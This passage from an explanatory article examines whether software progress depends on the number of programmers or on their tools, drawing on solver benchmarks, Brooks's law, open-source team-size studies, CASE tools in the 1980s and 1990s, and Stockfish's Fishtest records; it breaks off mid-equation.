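# Whether software progress depends on the number of skilled programmers and on tools that help write code

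## The question, and how software progress is measured

Software progress is improvement in computer programs, so that a newer version does more than an older one or does the same job with less computing. Programmers make these improvements with tools that range from compilers, which turn their code into instructions for a processor, to AI systems that now write code themselves. Faster computers help too, but that gain comes from hardware, and an old program gets much of it without any change to its code. How much software progress depends on the number of skilled programmers, and how much on their tools, is a question for both software engineering and the economics of research.

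The answer matters most for technologies that owe much of their improvement to software. If a shortage of skilled programmers is holding such a technology back, its pace depends on hiring and training. If tools can do the work, its pace depends on how good the tools are and who can afford to run them.

### A solver and a language model

A mathematical programming solver is a program that finds the best plan among many possible ones, such as the cheapest way to load a fleet of trucks. Firms use solvers in manufacturing, transport, finance and energy, according to HEP Journals' *An Overview of Mathematical Programming Solvers* (2026). In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer, and for each problem compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The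 new solvers were about nine times faster on linear programs, where every quantity can vary smoothly, and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, where some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. To measure the gain from hardware, the team also ran an unchanged old solver on a Pentium III and on the modern computer, where it was about 20 times faster. Software and hardware together therefore made solving roughly 180 times faster for linear programs and 1,000 times faster for mixed-integer programs.

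Those averages cover only problems that both generations could solve. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, no old solver could solve 149 of them even in a full day on the modern computer, while the new solvers typically needed under two minutes. Gains have continued since. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, puts the speed-up since the early 2000s at a thousandfold to a millionfold, including hardware improvements.

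Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared software and hardware progress more directly in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The researchers ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new computers, with about two decades between old and new. The two combinations performed similarly, with the new solvers on old computers doing slightly better.

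A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Here, software progress means reaching the same capability with less computation in training. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's older *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that it halved about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. That study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text, while the newer guess also includes later stages. The computation developers use to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

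The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. They track log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here in OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. These figures reflect hardware as well as software progress, because a bigger training run also lowers log-perplexity. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, but gives no breakdown.

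### Where people and tools could make a difference

The number of skilled people could matter to a single project, a technical field, or a whole economy. A project that grows from ten programmers to twenty might finish sooner or produce a better program. A field such as solver development might progress faster if more people worldwide worked in it. An economy might become more productive if it had more researchers of all kinds.

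An answer that holds at one scale, such as a single program, may not hold at another, such as all competing programs. Koch and colleagues found that a given algorithm in a given linear-programming solver often had not become faster, but the fastest choice in 2020 beat the fastest choice in 2001. In earlier tests, the leading commercial mixed-integer solvers performed about equally on average but differed by up to a factor of 1,000 on a single problem. Users gained partly from having several rival products to choose from, a benefit that a bigger team at any one company might never have provided.

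Tools could affect software progress in two ways. They can help programmers do more. A code-completion assistant, an AI tool that suggests the next lines as a programmer types, leaves the programmer to decide what to build and how. Tools can also do work that people did. A coding agent, an AI system that takes a task and then writes, runs and changes the code by itself, can produce a complete change that a person only has to read. Skilled people remain the limit if tools only make them faster, but extra computing power can substitute for extra staff once tools do the work. The same product can have both effects, and an experiment that times programmers with and without a tool measures only the first effect.

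### Measures of output, and what they miss

Time per task suits experiments, in which researchers give programmers a job, with or without a tool, and time them. It leaves out the quality of the code, how long someone else spends checking it, and whether the hours saved go into more software.

Records of code are easier to collect because they accumulate automatically as programmers work. Lines of code measure volume, so a programmer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones scores badly. Commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a program's code, depend on habit, and one programmer may make ten small commits for work that a colleague records as one large one. Pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the shared code, are closer to finished work because someone else normally reviews them first, but anyone can split one into five. Releases, the versions that a project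 publishes for its users, are closest to what the public gets, but a release may contain a spelling correction or a year's rewriting. All of these measures count activity, and none would show that a solver had become 50 times faster.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It describes the software itself, but it ignores new features, reliability and ease of use. It also depends heavily on the test. In Koch and colleagues' data, the speed-up for mixed-integer problems was 37 when they stopped every run after one hour and treated unsolved problems as solved at that moment. With a limit of 24 hours it was 335, and with a heavy penalty for unsolved problems it was 8,125. They settled on a factor of 50, for problems that both generations of solvers could solve, and counted the newly solvable problems separately. Even so, they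 warn that developers tune their products on these test collections, which makes the newer programs look better than they are.

Software progress is even harder to measure for language models, because developers can tune a model to a benchmark and much of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The gain also varies with the size of the training run, so a single yearly rate can't fully describe it. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger.

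Research on AI coding tools has not settled on a common measure. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 distinct markers, their term for the ways a study observes productivity or something close to it. A typical study used five. Markers with the same name are often measured in different ways. Task completion time, for example, may be recorded in seconds, in hours, as a percentage change, as a rating on an agree–disagree scale or as a remark in an interview. Time to approval and time to merge sound similar, but a pull request may be merged long after a colleague approves it. The reviewers could therefore usually compare the direction of two findings but not their size, and they did not try to pool the effects.

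Of the 167 results that Wittig and colleagues coded, 63.5 per cent were positive, about 10 per cent were negative, and the rest were neutral or mixed. The share of positive results was 71 per cent where developers reported their own impressions and 55 per cent where researchers measured something objective. Some questionnaires cannot record harm, because a developer who disagrees that a tool improved productivity may have noticed no change or may have slowed down. The percentages are also not the odds that a tool will work, because a handful of interviews counts as much as a large dataset and one paper often contributes several results. Wittig and colleagues sorted the markers into four main groups: the AI tool, the code and its repository, the work process, and the developers' own experience. There is no main group for how much computing the finished program needs, so this literature is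 mainly evidence about writing code and provides little evidence about software progress in the sense that matters for solvers.

### The law of motion for ideas

To connect effort with progress, economists use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

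A is the level of the technology, which for software means its efficiency, and its growth rate is the percentage gain per year. I is research effort, which researchers measure in people, spending or tests run. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how strongly the growth rate responds to effort at any given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises it by only about 41 per cent, as one would expect if people duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. β (beta) measures how much harder further gains become as past gains pile up. If β is zero, past gains make no difference.

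Suppose 100 engineers work on a program whose efficiency is 100 on some index and growing by 20 per cent a year. Let λ be 0.5 and β be 1. Because β is 1, a constant team adds the same 20 points every year. If the team instead doubles to 200 and stays there, it adds about 28 points a year, so growth immediately jumps to about 28 per cent. After ten years, efficiency is about 383 with the larger team and 300 with the smaller one. By then both are growing at only about 7 per cent a year, because each gain has become harder. The larger team's percentage lead keeps widening towards a limit of 41 per cent.

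That ceiling follows from r, the returns to research effort, which is λ divided by β. If effort stays 1 per cent higher, efficiency eventually ends up about r per cent higher. In the example r is 0.5, so doubling effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power 0.5, about 1.41. If β were 0.5, r would be 1 and doubling effort would eventually double efficiency. Whenever β is above zero, steady efficiency growth requires ever more effort. With r at 0.5, efficiency that grows 10 per cent a year needs effort that grows 20 per cent a year.

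If λ is zero, effort drops out of the equation, since any number to the power zero is 1. Progress then runs at the same pace with 100 engineers or 10,000. Few people would believe that literally, and an estimate near zero may equally mean that the researchers counted the wrong kind of effort. Erdil and colleagues treat ruling out zero as the minimum standard for any measure of effort, and many measures fail it. For the United States from 1948 to 2014, they used the number of researchers as effort and economy-wide productivity as A, and could not rule out zero (p = 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The two series rise together so closely that 67 years of data carry about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

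Choosing the right I is hard for software too. For a chess program, one could count the people on the leading projects or everyone who researches game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so the same progress implies a lower r. A count of people also omits tools and the computing power used in experiments. If better tools let each programmer do more, researchers who count only people will attribute the tools' contribution to the programmers.

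### How easily one input replaces another

The equation treats all effort as a single quantity, so it does not show whether computing power or an AI tool can replace a missing programmer. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. When butter becomes more expensive, bakers switch to margarine in large amounts, so the elasticity between the two is well above 1. When drivers become more expensive, a taxi firm still needs one for each car on the road, so the elasticity between cars and drivers is close to zero.

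When the elasticity between two inputs is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so a taxi firm with 50 drivers on shift gains almost nothing from its hundredth car. Writing and reviewing code may be related in this way. If the elasticity between them is low, and AI tools make writing almost effortless while review still takes a skilled person, review becomes the bottleneck, the stage that limits output, and most of the extra code waits to be reviewed.

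## IBM's OS/360 and the effect of adding programmers

The best-known evidence on whether extra programmers speed up a software project comes from OS/360, the operating system that managed the hardware and ran other programs on IBM's System/360 computers. IBM announced the computers in 1964 and released the first version of OS/360 in March 1966. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of the hardware, ran the software project in 1964 and 1965.

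At its peak, the OS/360 project employed more than 1,000 people, including programmers, writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks estimated that designing, building and documenting the system took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. OS/360 was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. Brooks added programmers as the schedule slipped, and later concluded that this had delayed the project further.

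Brooks's law sums up that conclusion: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called it an outrageous oversimplification. It applies only to projects already behind schedule, so it does not imply that a large team is slower than a small one when both work on a project from the start. It also concerns the finishing date, whereas most later researchers measured output per person.

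### Why extra people can delay a project

Managers in the 1960s measured jobs in man-months, as if 12 people could do in one month what three could do in four. Brooks accepted that the cost of a job depends on people multiplied by months, but argued that progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task and never need to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. Much of programming can't be split this way because debugging has to happen in sequence. Brooks's rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. On that schedule, a tool that halved the time spent writing code would shorten the project by only a twelfth.

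Newcomers also need training, which takes experienced people away from their work. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job of 12 person-months, and they reach the first of four milestones after two months instead of one. Assuming only the first part was underestimated, 9 person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. Five people then have one month to do the remaining 7 person-months of work. The team must also divide the job again, which wastes some of the work already done, and test for longer. Brooks concluded the project would finish as late as if nobody had joined.

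That conclusion depends heavily on extra work that Brooks did not estimate. Without new staff, the original three would finish after five months. If training were the only extra work, the team of five would finish after about 4.4 months, late but still sooner than the original three. For both teams to finish at the same time, dividing the work again and testing for longer would have to add about three person-months, a quarter of the original job.

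In the 1980s, Tarek Abdel-Hamid used a computer simulation of a software project that included hiring, training and communication. In later work with Stuart Madnick, he concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. New people help only if they join early enough to make up for the time spent training them. A simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so this result shows that Brooks's law can fail, but not how often it does.

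Communication also takes more time as a team grows. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 links, because each person has n−1 colleagues and each link joins two people. Ten people have 45 links and 20 people have 190. If each link takes one hour of both people's 40-hour week, a team of 10 has 310 hours left for other work. A team of 20 has 420, about a third more for twice the people, and a team of 30 has only 330.

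Real teams avoid this by limiting who needs to talk to whom. Brooks favoured Harlan Mills's proposal for teams of about ten, in which one very good programmer designs and writes the program while the others support them. That programmer's skill matters a great deal. Brooks cites a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst, and the gap in the speed and memory use of their programs was about fivefold. Years of experience did not predict performance.

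Brooks still did not think that small teams could replace large ones. If ten people had built OS/360, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and easier communication had made them seven times faster again, they would still have needed about ten years, and the product might have been obsolete by then. Brooks did not expect tools to remove the problem either. In a 1986 essay, he argued that no single advance would raise productivity tenfold within a decade. A big system that has to be finished soon therefore needs many people, even though each of them gets less done.

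### Boehm's cost formula

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American company TRW, published a formula for estimating the cost of software in 1981. The model is called COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model, and in its basic form it is:

effort = a × size^b

Boehm's formula estimates effort as a × size^b, with effort in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. He estimated a and b from the records of past projects. If b is 1, a program twice as long takes twice the effort. Boehm put b at 1.05 for small teams doing familiar work and at 1.20 for software that must meet tight hardware and operating constraints. For that harder type, a is 3.6, so a program of 50,000 lines takes about 394 person-months and one of 100,000 lines about 904. Doubling the size multiplies the effort by about 2.3, so each person writes about 13 per cent less code per month.

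COCOMO relates effort to program length, so it does not directly show what happens when a manager adds people to a program. The evidence that long programs take disproportionately more effort is also mixed. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) describes an earlier analysis of more than 600 projects at Finnish companies, which found no significant departure from effort growing in proportion to length. The evidence on team size was closer to Brooks's view. Researchers who studied more than 4,000 industrial projects concluded that doubling the team does not halve the time.

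### Team size in open-source projects

Open-source projects are useful for studying team size because every commit has a public record of its author and date. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, divided the histories of 164 open-source projects into five-day periods and counted the active developers and commits in each. On average, commits grew in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power 4/3. Twice as many active developers therefore made about 2.5 times as many commits, or about 26 per cent more per person. The effect was strongest in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers in total.

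One possible reason is that people prompt each other's work, as when one developer fixes an error in another's commit. Another is that a few people write most of the code in these projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case newcomers do not make anyone else more productive. Both counts also come from the same five days, so an approaching release could lead more developers to contribute and each of them to do more, without either increase causing the other.

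Scholtes and colleagues found the opposite in 58 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted everyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured weekly output by the number of characters changed. When a team doubled in size, output per active developer fell by about 22 per cent. Output per team member, which also counts people who were inactive that week, fell by about 45 per cent, so the team produced only about 10 per cent more in total. Team size explained just 8 per cent of the variation in output per active developer and 25 per cent of the variation in output per team member, so these figures are poor predictions for any particular team.

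Scholtes and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to counting commits. Developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid clashing with colleagues, which makes large teams look more productive than they are. But in their data, commits per active developer also fell by about 15 per cent with each doubling of team size, so the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation.

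The choice of projects probably matters more. Scholtes and colleagues included only projects that had attracted at least 50 developers over their history, while 134 of the 164 projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50. Maillart and Sornette replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) that their result holds for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time and that the opposite may hold for larger projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) summarises research by Murić and colleagues that fits this account. In projects with fewer than 20 contributors, output grew faster than team size, but the effect weakened once teams passed ten people.

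In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to settle how team size affects output per person. Three of the four researchers had also written the 2015 paper, so this was not an independent check. Because most GitHub projects are tiny, they drew similar numbers of projects from each of ten size bands, for a sample of 201 projects with between 2 and 1,711 developers. On all eight of their measures of code output, output per person fell by between 13 and 21 per cent for each doubling of team size. Only two measures showed signs of an ideal team size above one person, at 7 and 19 people.

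Gote and colleagues explain the earlier disagreement as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of several groups reverses when researchers combine the groups. Developers who edit code written by many colleagues tend to produce more, and in projects of up to about 50 people, developers in larger teams edit the code of more colleagues. In a sample full of small projects, output per person can therefore rise with team size, even if it falls among teams whose members work with the same number of colleagues. When Gote and colleagues held these patterns of collaboration constant, each doubling of the team cut output per person by 22 to 30 per cent.

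This account is a conjecture, and the larger figures need careful interpretation. Someone who writes a lot of code will naturally touch more colleagues' code, so working with many colleagues may be a result of high output as well as a cause. If bigger teams do create useful collaboration, holding collaboration constant also removes a real benefit of growth. The simpler figures, of 13 to 21 per cent, are a better guide to what happens as projects grow. They imply that a team that doubles in size still produces roughly 60 to 75 per cent more code, whereas Brooks described a project that finishes later because people joined it.

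Extracting the data adds further uncertainty. In *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), Hoess, Paradis and colleagues repeated three studies of software projects using four programs for collecting repository data. The broad conclusions of two studies held, but the underlying numbers often differed substantially. In the third, the differences were large enough to change the conclusion.

Like other counts of activity, these measures of output do not capture software progress itself.

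### From one project to a whole field

The extra work Brooks described arises among people who work on the same program. A hundred people in one team have 4,950 possible links between them, while the same people in ten separate teams of ten have 450. Sornette and colleagues made a similar point with a simple model of a city where people work closely within their own groups and loosely or not at all with everyone else. If most people belong to small groups, the city's total output grows in proportion to its population, whatever happens to productivity inside each group. A software field could likewise add many more programmers by forming new teams, even if its existing teams were already too big.

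Separate teams may duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ in the law of motion for ideas, but they also give users competing programs to choose from, as with mathematical solvers. The records of a single project cannot show either effect.

How far the lessons of OS/360 apply to a field therefore depends on how the field divides its work. When dozens of independent teams compete, a limit on the useful size of each team is weak evidence of how many skilled people the field can use. But if one large program accounts for most of the progress, the limits on that project also limit the field.

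## Computer-aided software engineering tools in the 1980s and 1990s

When each extra programmer adds less than the last, a manager can try giving the existing ones better tools. In the 1980s, software companies sold computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools for this purpose. A CASE tool drew diagrams of a planned program, stored the design and generated code from it. The sellers had some reason for optimism, because earlier tools had raised programmers' output several times over.

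### Compilers and high-level languages

The first programmers wrote the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. From the late 1940s, assemblers let them use short names instead, but they still wrote roughly one line per instruction. In high-level languages such as Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, one line could stand for many instructions, which a compiler generated.

John Backus, who led the Fortran project, and colleagues described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. Its 47 statements became about 1,000 machine instructions, which the programmer guessed might have taken three days to write by hand, or about six times as long. Broader evidence came from Multics, an operating system written mostly in the high-level language PL/I. Its developers produced about 1,200 finished lines per person per year. Brooks noticed that programmers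 using assemblers wrote about as many lines, although each line of PL/I did the work of three to five instructions. He concluded that a suitable high-level language could raise productivity as much as fivefold. The figure is rough because it comes from comparing different teams on different projects.

Compilers also make the finished program faster by rearranging its instructions. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that 36 years of research on this had made programs about four times faster on the same hardware. That is roughly 4 per cent a year, compared with nearly 12 per cent a year for linear-programming solvers, which have made a ninefold gain since 2001. By these estimates, compilers improved the speed of writing software far more than the efficiency of the finished programs.

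### From diagram to generated code

Banker and Kauffman's *Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (1991) divides CASE tools by the stage of work they supported. Upper CASE tools helped with analysis and design, lower CASE tools helped with writing and testing code, and integrated tools covered both.

A developer using an integrated tool first drew diagrams of the data a business kept, such as clients and trades, and of how each task broke down into smaller ones. The developer then laid out the screens and reports and wrote the calculations in a simple language. The tool saved this work in a central database, called the repository, where colleagues could search for and reuse it. It then generated code in ordinary languages such as COBOL or C for each kind of computer that would run the program.

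Claims about how much these tools raised productivity varied enormously. IBM advertised gains of 20 to 30 per cent, Sony reported 600 per cent on a limited range of programs, and press estimates reached about 10,000 per cent. Other users reported little or no gain. Few firms could check, since 74 per cent of the 196 CASE users in a 1989 survey had no programme for measuring productivity.

Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, argued that it made economic sense to substitute capital, in the form of tools, for labour because qualified developers were scarce and demand for software was growing.

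### Code reuse at First Boston

The strongest measured gains came from First Boston, a New York investment bank. Its software had to run on personal computers, minicomputers and mainframes, so the bank needed three sets of highly paid specialists. In late 1986 the bank committed $65 million to building its own integrated tool, High Productivity Systems (HPS), and a new set of trading programs. With HPS, a developer could write a program once, in one language, for all three kinds of computer.

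Banker and Kauffman studied 20 of the resulting projects, 13 from the first year of HPS and seven from the second. They measured output in function points, which count what a program offers its users (inputs, outputs, files, enquiries and links to other programs) and adjust for complexity. Function points avoid comparing lines of code across languages. They do not measure how much computing a program needs, so the study concerns the speed of producing software. The researchers measured labour from the bank's charging records.

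| Function points per person-month | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online projects (immediate response to users) | 32.1 | 135.4 | 4.2 |
| Batch projects (processing in bulk) | 9.4 | 38.4 | 4.1 |
| All projects | 15.6 | 121.6 | 7.8 |

The nearly eightfold rise overall is misleading because eight of the 13 projects in the first year were batch projects, which were much slower to build, compared with only one of the seven in the second year. Within each type, output per person-month rose about fourfold, though the batch figure depends on a single second-year project.

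The baseline is also uncertain because First Boston had not measured productivity before 1987. Banker and Kauffman instead used consultants' estimates of 8 to 10 function points per person-month at large financial institutions, which the bank's managers thought applied to their own earlier work. Against that baseline, batch projects in the first year were no more productive than before the bank adopted the tool, while second-year projects overall were at least 12 times as productive.

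Reuse accounts for much of the difference between the years. New pieces made up 55 per cent of the average program in the first year and 25 per cent in the second, weighted by project size. In the researchers' statistical model, a project whose share of new pieces was 1 per cent lower delivered about 1.9 per cent more function points for the same labour. Doubling the labour on a project raised its output by only about 46 per cent in the model, which fits the pattern of larger teams producing less per person. However, part of the link between reuse and productivity comes from how productivity was measured. A project got full credit for a screen that an earlier project had built, while the labour of building it was counted only in the earlier project.

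The results also leave out the cost of the tool. The 20 projects used about 55 person-years of labour, which would cost $11 million even at $200,000 per person-year. The investment in HPS was $65 million, and later estimates put it as high as $100 million. HPS could pay for itself only through many more projects or through sales to others. First Boston did sell its trading software to a rival bank, Kidder Peabody, in 1988.

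Two features of the study probably make the tool look better than it was. The people who had commissioned and built HPS at the bank supplied the data from Seer Technologies. Banker and Kauffman also dropped one very unproductive project as an outlier, because its specifications kept changing and its schedule was interrupted. Changing specifications are common in software development, and a tool that generates code does little to prevent them.

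The only evidence on whether HPS reduced the need for skilled people comes from interviews. Managers said that newcomers became productive in about two months and that reliable tools mattered more than the skill of individual developers. Banker and Kauffman did not test either claim.

Having a repository did not guarantee reuse. *Factors Affecting Code Reuse* describes a large financial institution where programmers were still missing many opportunities to reuse code two years after it introduced an integrated tool. The institution had not changed how it organised the work.

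### Tools left on the shelf

Most buyers made less use of CASE tools than First Boston did. Kemerer cites an unnamed study which found that a year after introduction, 70 per cent of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25 per cent were used by only one group, and 5 per cent were widely used but below capacity. In a separate survey of 63 leading organisations, only 24 per cent used CASE.

Kemerer's explanation is that developers are at first slower with a new tool than they were with the old methods. An integrated tool takes especially long to learn because it covers every stage of the work. Buyers who expect an immediate gain see productivity fall and give up. Kemerer presented no new data, and the forecasts he collected of how long the slowdown would last ranged from about six months to more than two years.

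One of those forecasts, from the newsletter CASE Outlook, was that productivity would fall by half for six months, return to its old level for another six, and then run 30 to 50 per cent above it. A team would lose three months of output in the first six months and need six to ten months of higher productivity to recover it, so it would break even 18 to 22 months after introducing the tool. Smyth (1997), in *CASE*, reports that about a third of users abandoned their package within two years, so some of them may have stopped shortly before they would have broken even.

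Some users who gave up CASE tools may have been right to do so. Smyth writes that most reports found better quality but limited gains in productivity. One example was a Queensland government department that a CASE supplier had recommended as a successful customer. Developers there valued the tool for keeping documents consistent and tracking versions, but they found its links to database development and code generation inadequate, so they used it only for the early stages. The department's director of IT services still thought the purchase worthwhile.

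In *Software Development Methods and Tools*, Phillips, Kemp and Hedderley (2005) describe a survey in which only 46 of the 350 departments that replied had adopted CASE. Of the adopters, 95 per cent used it to describe data and processes, but only 39 per cent used it for testing and validation, the longest stage of a project by Brooks's rule of thumb.

In 1996 Juhani Iivari, a Finnish information systems researcher, published *Why Are CASE Tools Not Used?* *The Individual Deployment of Systems Development Methodologies* (Huisman and Iivari, 2002) summarises the article's main results, which concern management more than the tools. Developers used CASE less when use was voluntary and more when managers supported it. Belief that the tool was better than the old way was associated with heavier use across whole organisations, but not among individual developers. Phillips and colleagues list Iivari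 among the researchers who found the tools' complexity to be an obstacle, whereas Huisman and Iivari call the evidence on complexity inconclusive.

If developers avoid a tool unless their managers insist, the most likely reasons are that it does little for them or that the benefit goes to someone else, such as the colleague who later maintains the program. The research could not establish which reason applied to CASE tools. Iivari (1995) wrote that existing studies of CASE's effectiveness relied entirely on people's perceptions. This is true of most of the literature, though First Boston's labour records are an exception. *A critique of the methods for measuring the impact of CASE software* similarly found that the few empirical studies were inconclusive but suggested no appreciable gain in productivity.

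### No Silver Bullet

Fred Brooks's 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, such as working out exactly what the program should do and designing parts that fit together. Accidental difficulties come from the means of expressing that design, such as an awkward language or a slow computer. High-level languages helped so much because they removed a great deal of accidental work. Brooks thought the tools of the 1980s were aimed at the accidental work that remained.

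If accidental work takes up nine tenths of a project, removing all of it leaves one tenth of the work, so the project goes ten times faster. If accidental work takes up less than nine tenths, even a tool that removes all of it cannot give a tenfold gain.

The general formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about parallel computers in 1967:

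speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that a tool affects, and k is how many times faster the tool makes that share. If a tool makes half the work in a 100-day project five times faster, s is 0.5 and k is 5. The affected half shrinks from 50 days to 10 and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 60 days, a speed-up of about 1.67. Even if the tool did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.

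The formula explains the weak results of many CASE tools quite well. By Brooks's rule of thumb, writing code takes a sixth of the schedule, so a tool that only generated code, however perfectly, would speed up a project by at most 1.2 times. The formula also explains why First Boston did better. A fourfold gain requires a tool to affect at least three quarters of the work, and reuse can do that because a finished piece comes with its design and much of its testing already done. Brooks considered reuse a promising approach. He pointed out that buying a program avoids the essential work of building it, and that if n users share a program, its developers are in effect n times as productive.

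The formula assumes that the stages of a project always come in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero). Real teams can vary the proportions somewhat. If code takes less work to write, they can build three rough versions and let users choose, instead of spending weeks on a specification. The gain can then be larger than the formula predicts.

### Replies to Brooks

Brad Cox, who helped create the programming language Objective-C, proposed a market in standard software components in 1990. Programmers would buy most parts, as engineers do, instead of writing each one from scratch. Kemerer cites research suggesting that less than 15 per cent of new code is unique to its application, so there was plenty to share. The difficulties were finding a suitable part, trusting it and paying its maker.

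The computer scientist David Harel argued in 1992 that Brooks was too pessimistic about the essential part of software work. Harel had developed diagrams that a computer could run, which let designers test a system's behaviour before anyone wrote its code. He also imagined Brooks writing the same essay in 1952, just before high-level languages arrived, and being proved wrong. Brooks replied in 1995 that the comparison failed because accidental work had dominated in the 1950s, so there was far more of it to remove. He estimated that it now made up half or less of the total, though he acknowledged that this was only an opinion. If the share is half, removing accidental work could at most double productivity.

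The dispute depends almost entirely on how much of programmers' work is accidental, which nobody had measured. In a 2020 essay, the software engineer Dan Luu argued that Brooks was badly wrong about this. In Luu's experience, programmers still spend much of their time on accidental work, and newer tools have made some jobs far more than ten times quicker than in 1986. Part of the disagreement is about which work counts as essential. Searching a huge collection of records once meant designing a special program, and now it may take a one-line query. An observer in 1986 could reasonably have called that design work essential.

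Brooks doubted in 1986 that AI would help much, because he thought the hard part of programming was deciding what to say and saw little prospect of a machine doing that. Coding agents now draft specifications, propose designs and write tests as well as code. The formula still applies, but s, the share of work that tools speed up, is no longer limited to the accidental part. If agents did 95 per cent of all the work in almost no time, the gain could be at most twentyfold, and that limit would rise as people handed over more decisions.

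Some of the essential work is hard to hand over to an agent, however capable it is. A payroll program has to follow tax law and fit an office's existing systems and habits, and its users may not know what they want until they have tried a version. An agent can produce versions quickly, but people still need time to try them and judge them. Brooks's argument therefore still mostly holds when people have to decide whether the result is right. It is much weaker when a computer can check the result, as when the task is to make a solver faster without changing its answers, because an agent can then propose a change, test it and try again without waiting for anyone.

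## The Stockfish chess engine and the returns to research effort

Chess engines, programs that choose chess moves, are an example of software whose improvements a computer can check. Stockfish is a free engine and one of the strongest in the world. Its code is public, and anyone can propose a change. A system called Fishtest sends each proposal to volunteers' computers, which play games between the changed version and the current one. Developers normally adopt a change only if it does well enough in these games.

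This routine gives Stockfish two records that most software projects lack, the measured playing strength of successive versions and the number of tests Fishtest completes each day. Erdil and colleagues used these records, which begin in 2013, to estimate λ and β in the law of motion for ideas, and therefore r, the returns to research effort. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their paper as the most detailed study of the returns to software research so far.

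### From playing strength to efficiency

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a lead of 100 points should win about 64 per cent of the available points in a long match. An engine also plays better if it has more time to think, so a gain in strength can be converted into the extra computing that would have produced the same gain. Erdil and colleagues used this formula:

efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

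ΔE is the difference in Elo points between two versions. The constant reflects the Stockfish project's measurements of how much strength extra speed adds, and a major contributor recommended it. With this constant, a gain of 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the computing. A version 300 points stronger can therefore match the old one with about an eighth of the computing.

Most changes to Stockfish add very little, but its efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network that had learned to evaluate positions from examples. Until then, the engine had evaluated positions with rules that people had written and tuned, such as how much a safe king is worth. The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had devised the neural network method in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

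### Fitting the law of motion

The law of motion can be rewritten so that it describes the progress between any two dates:

A₂^β − A₁^β = βθ × (the sum of I^λ over the days between)

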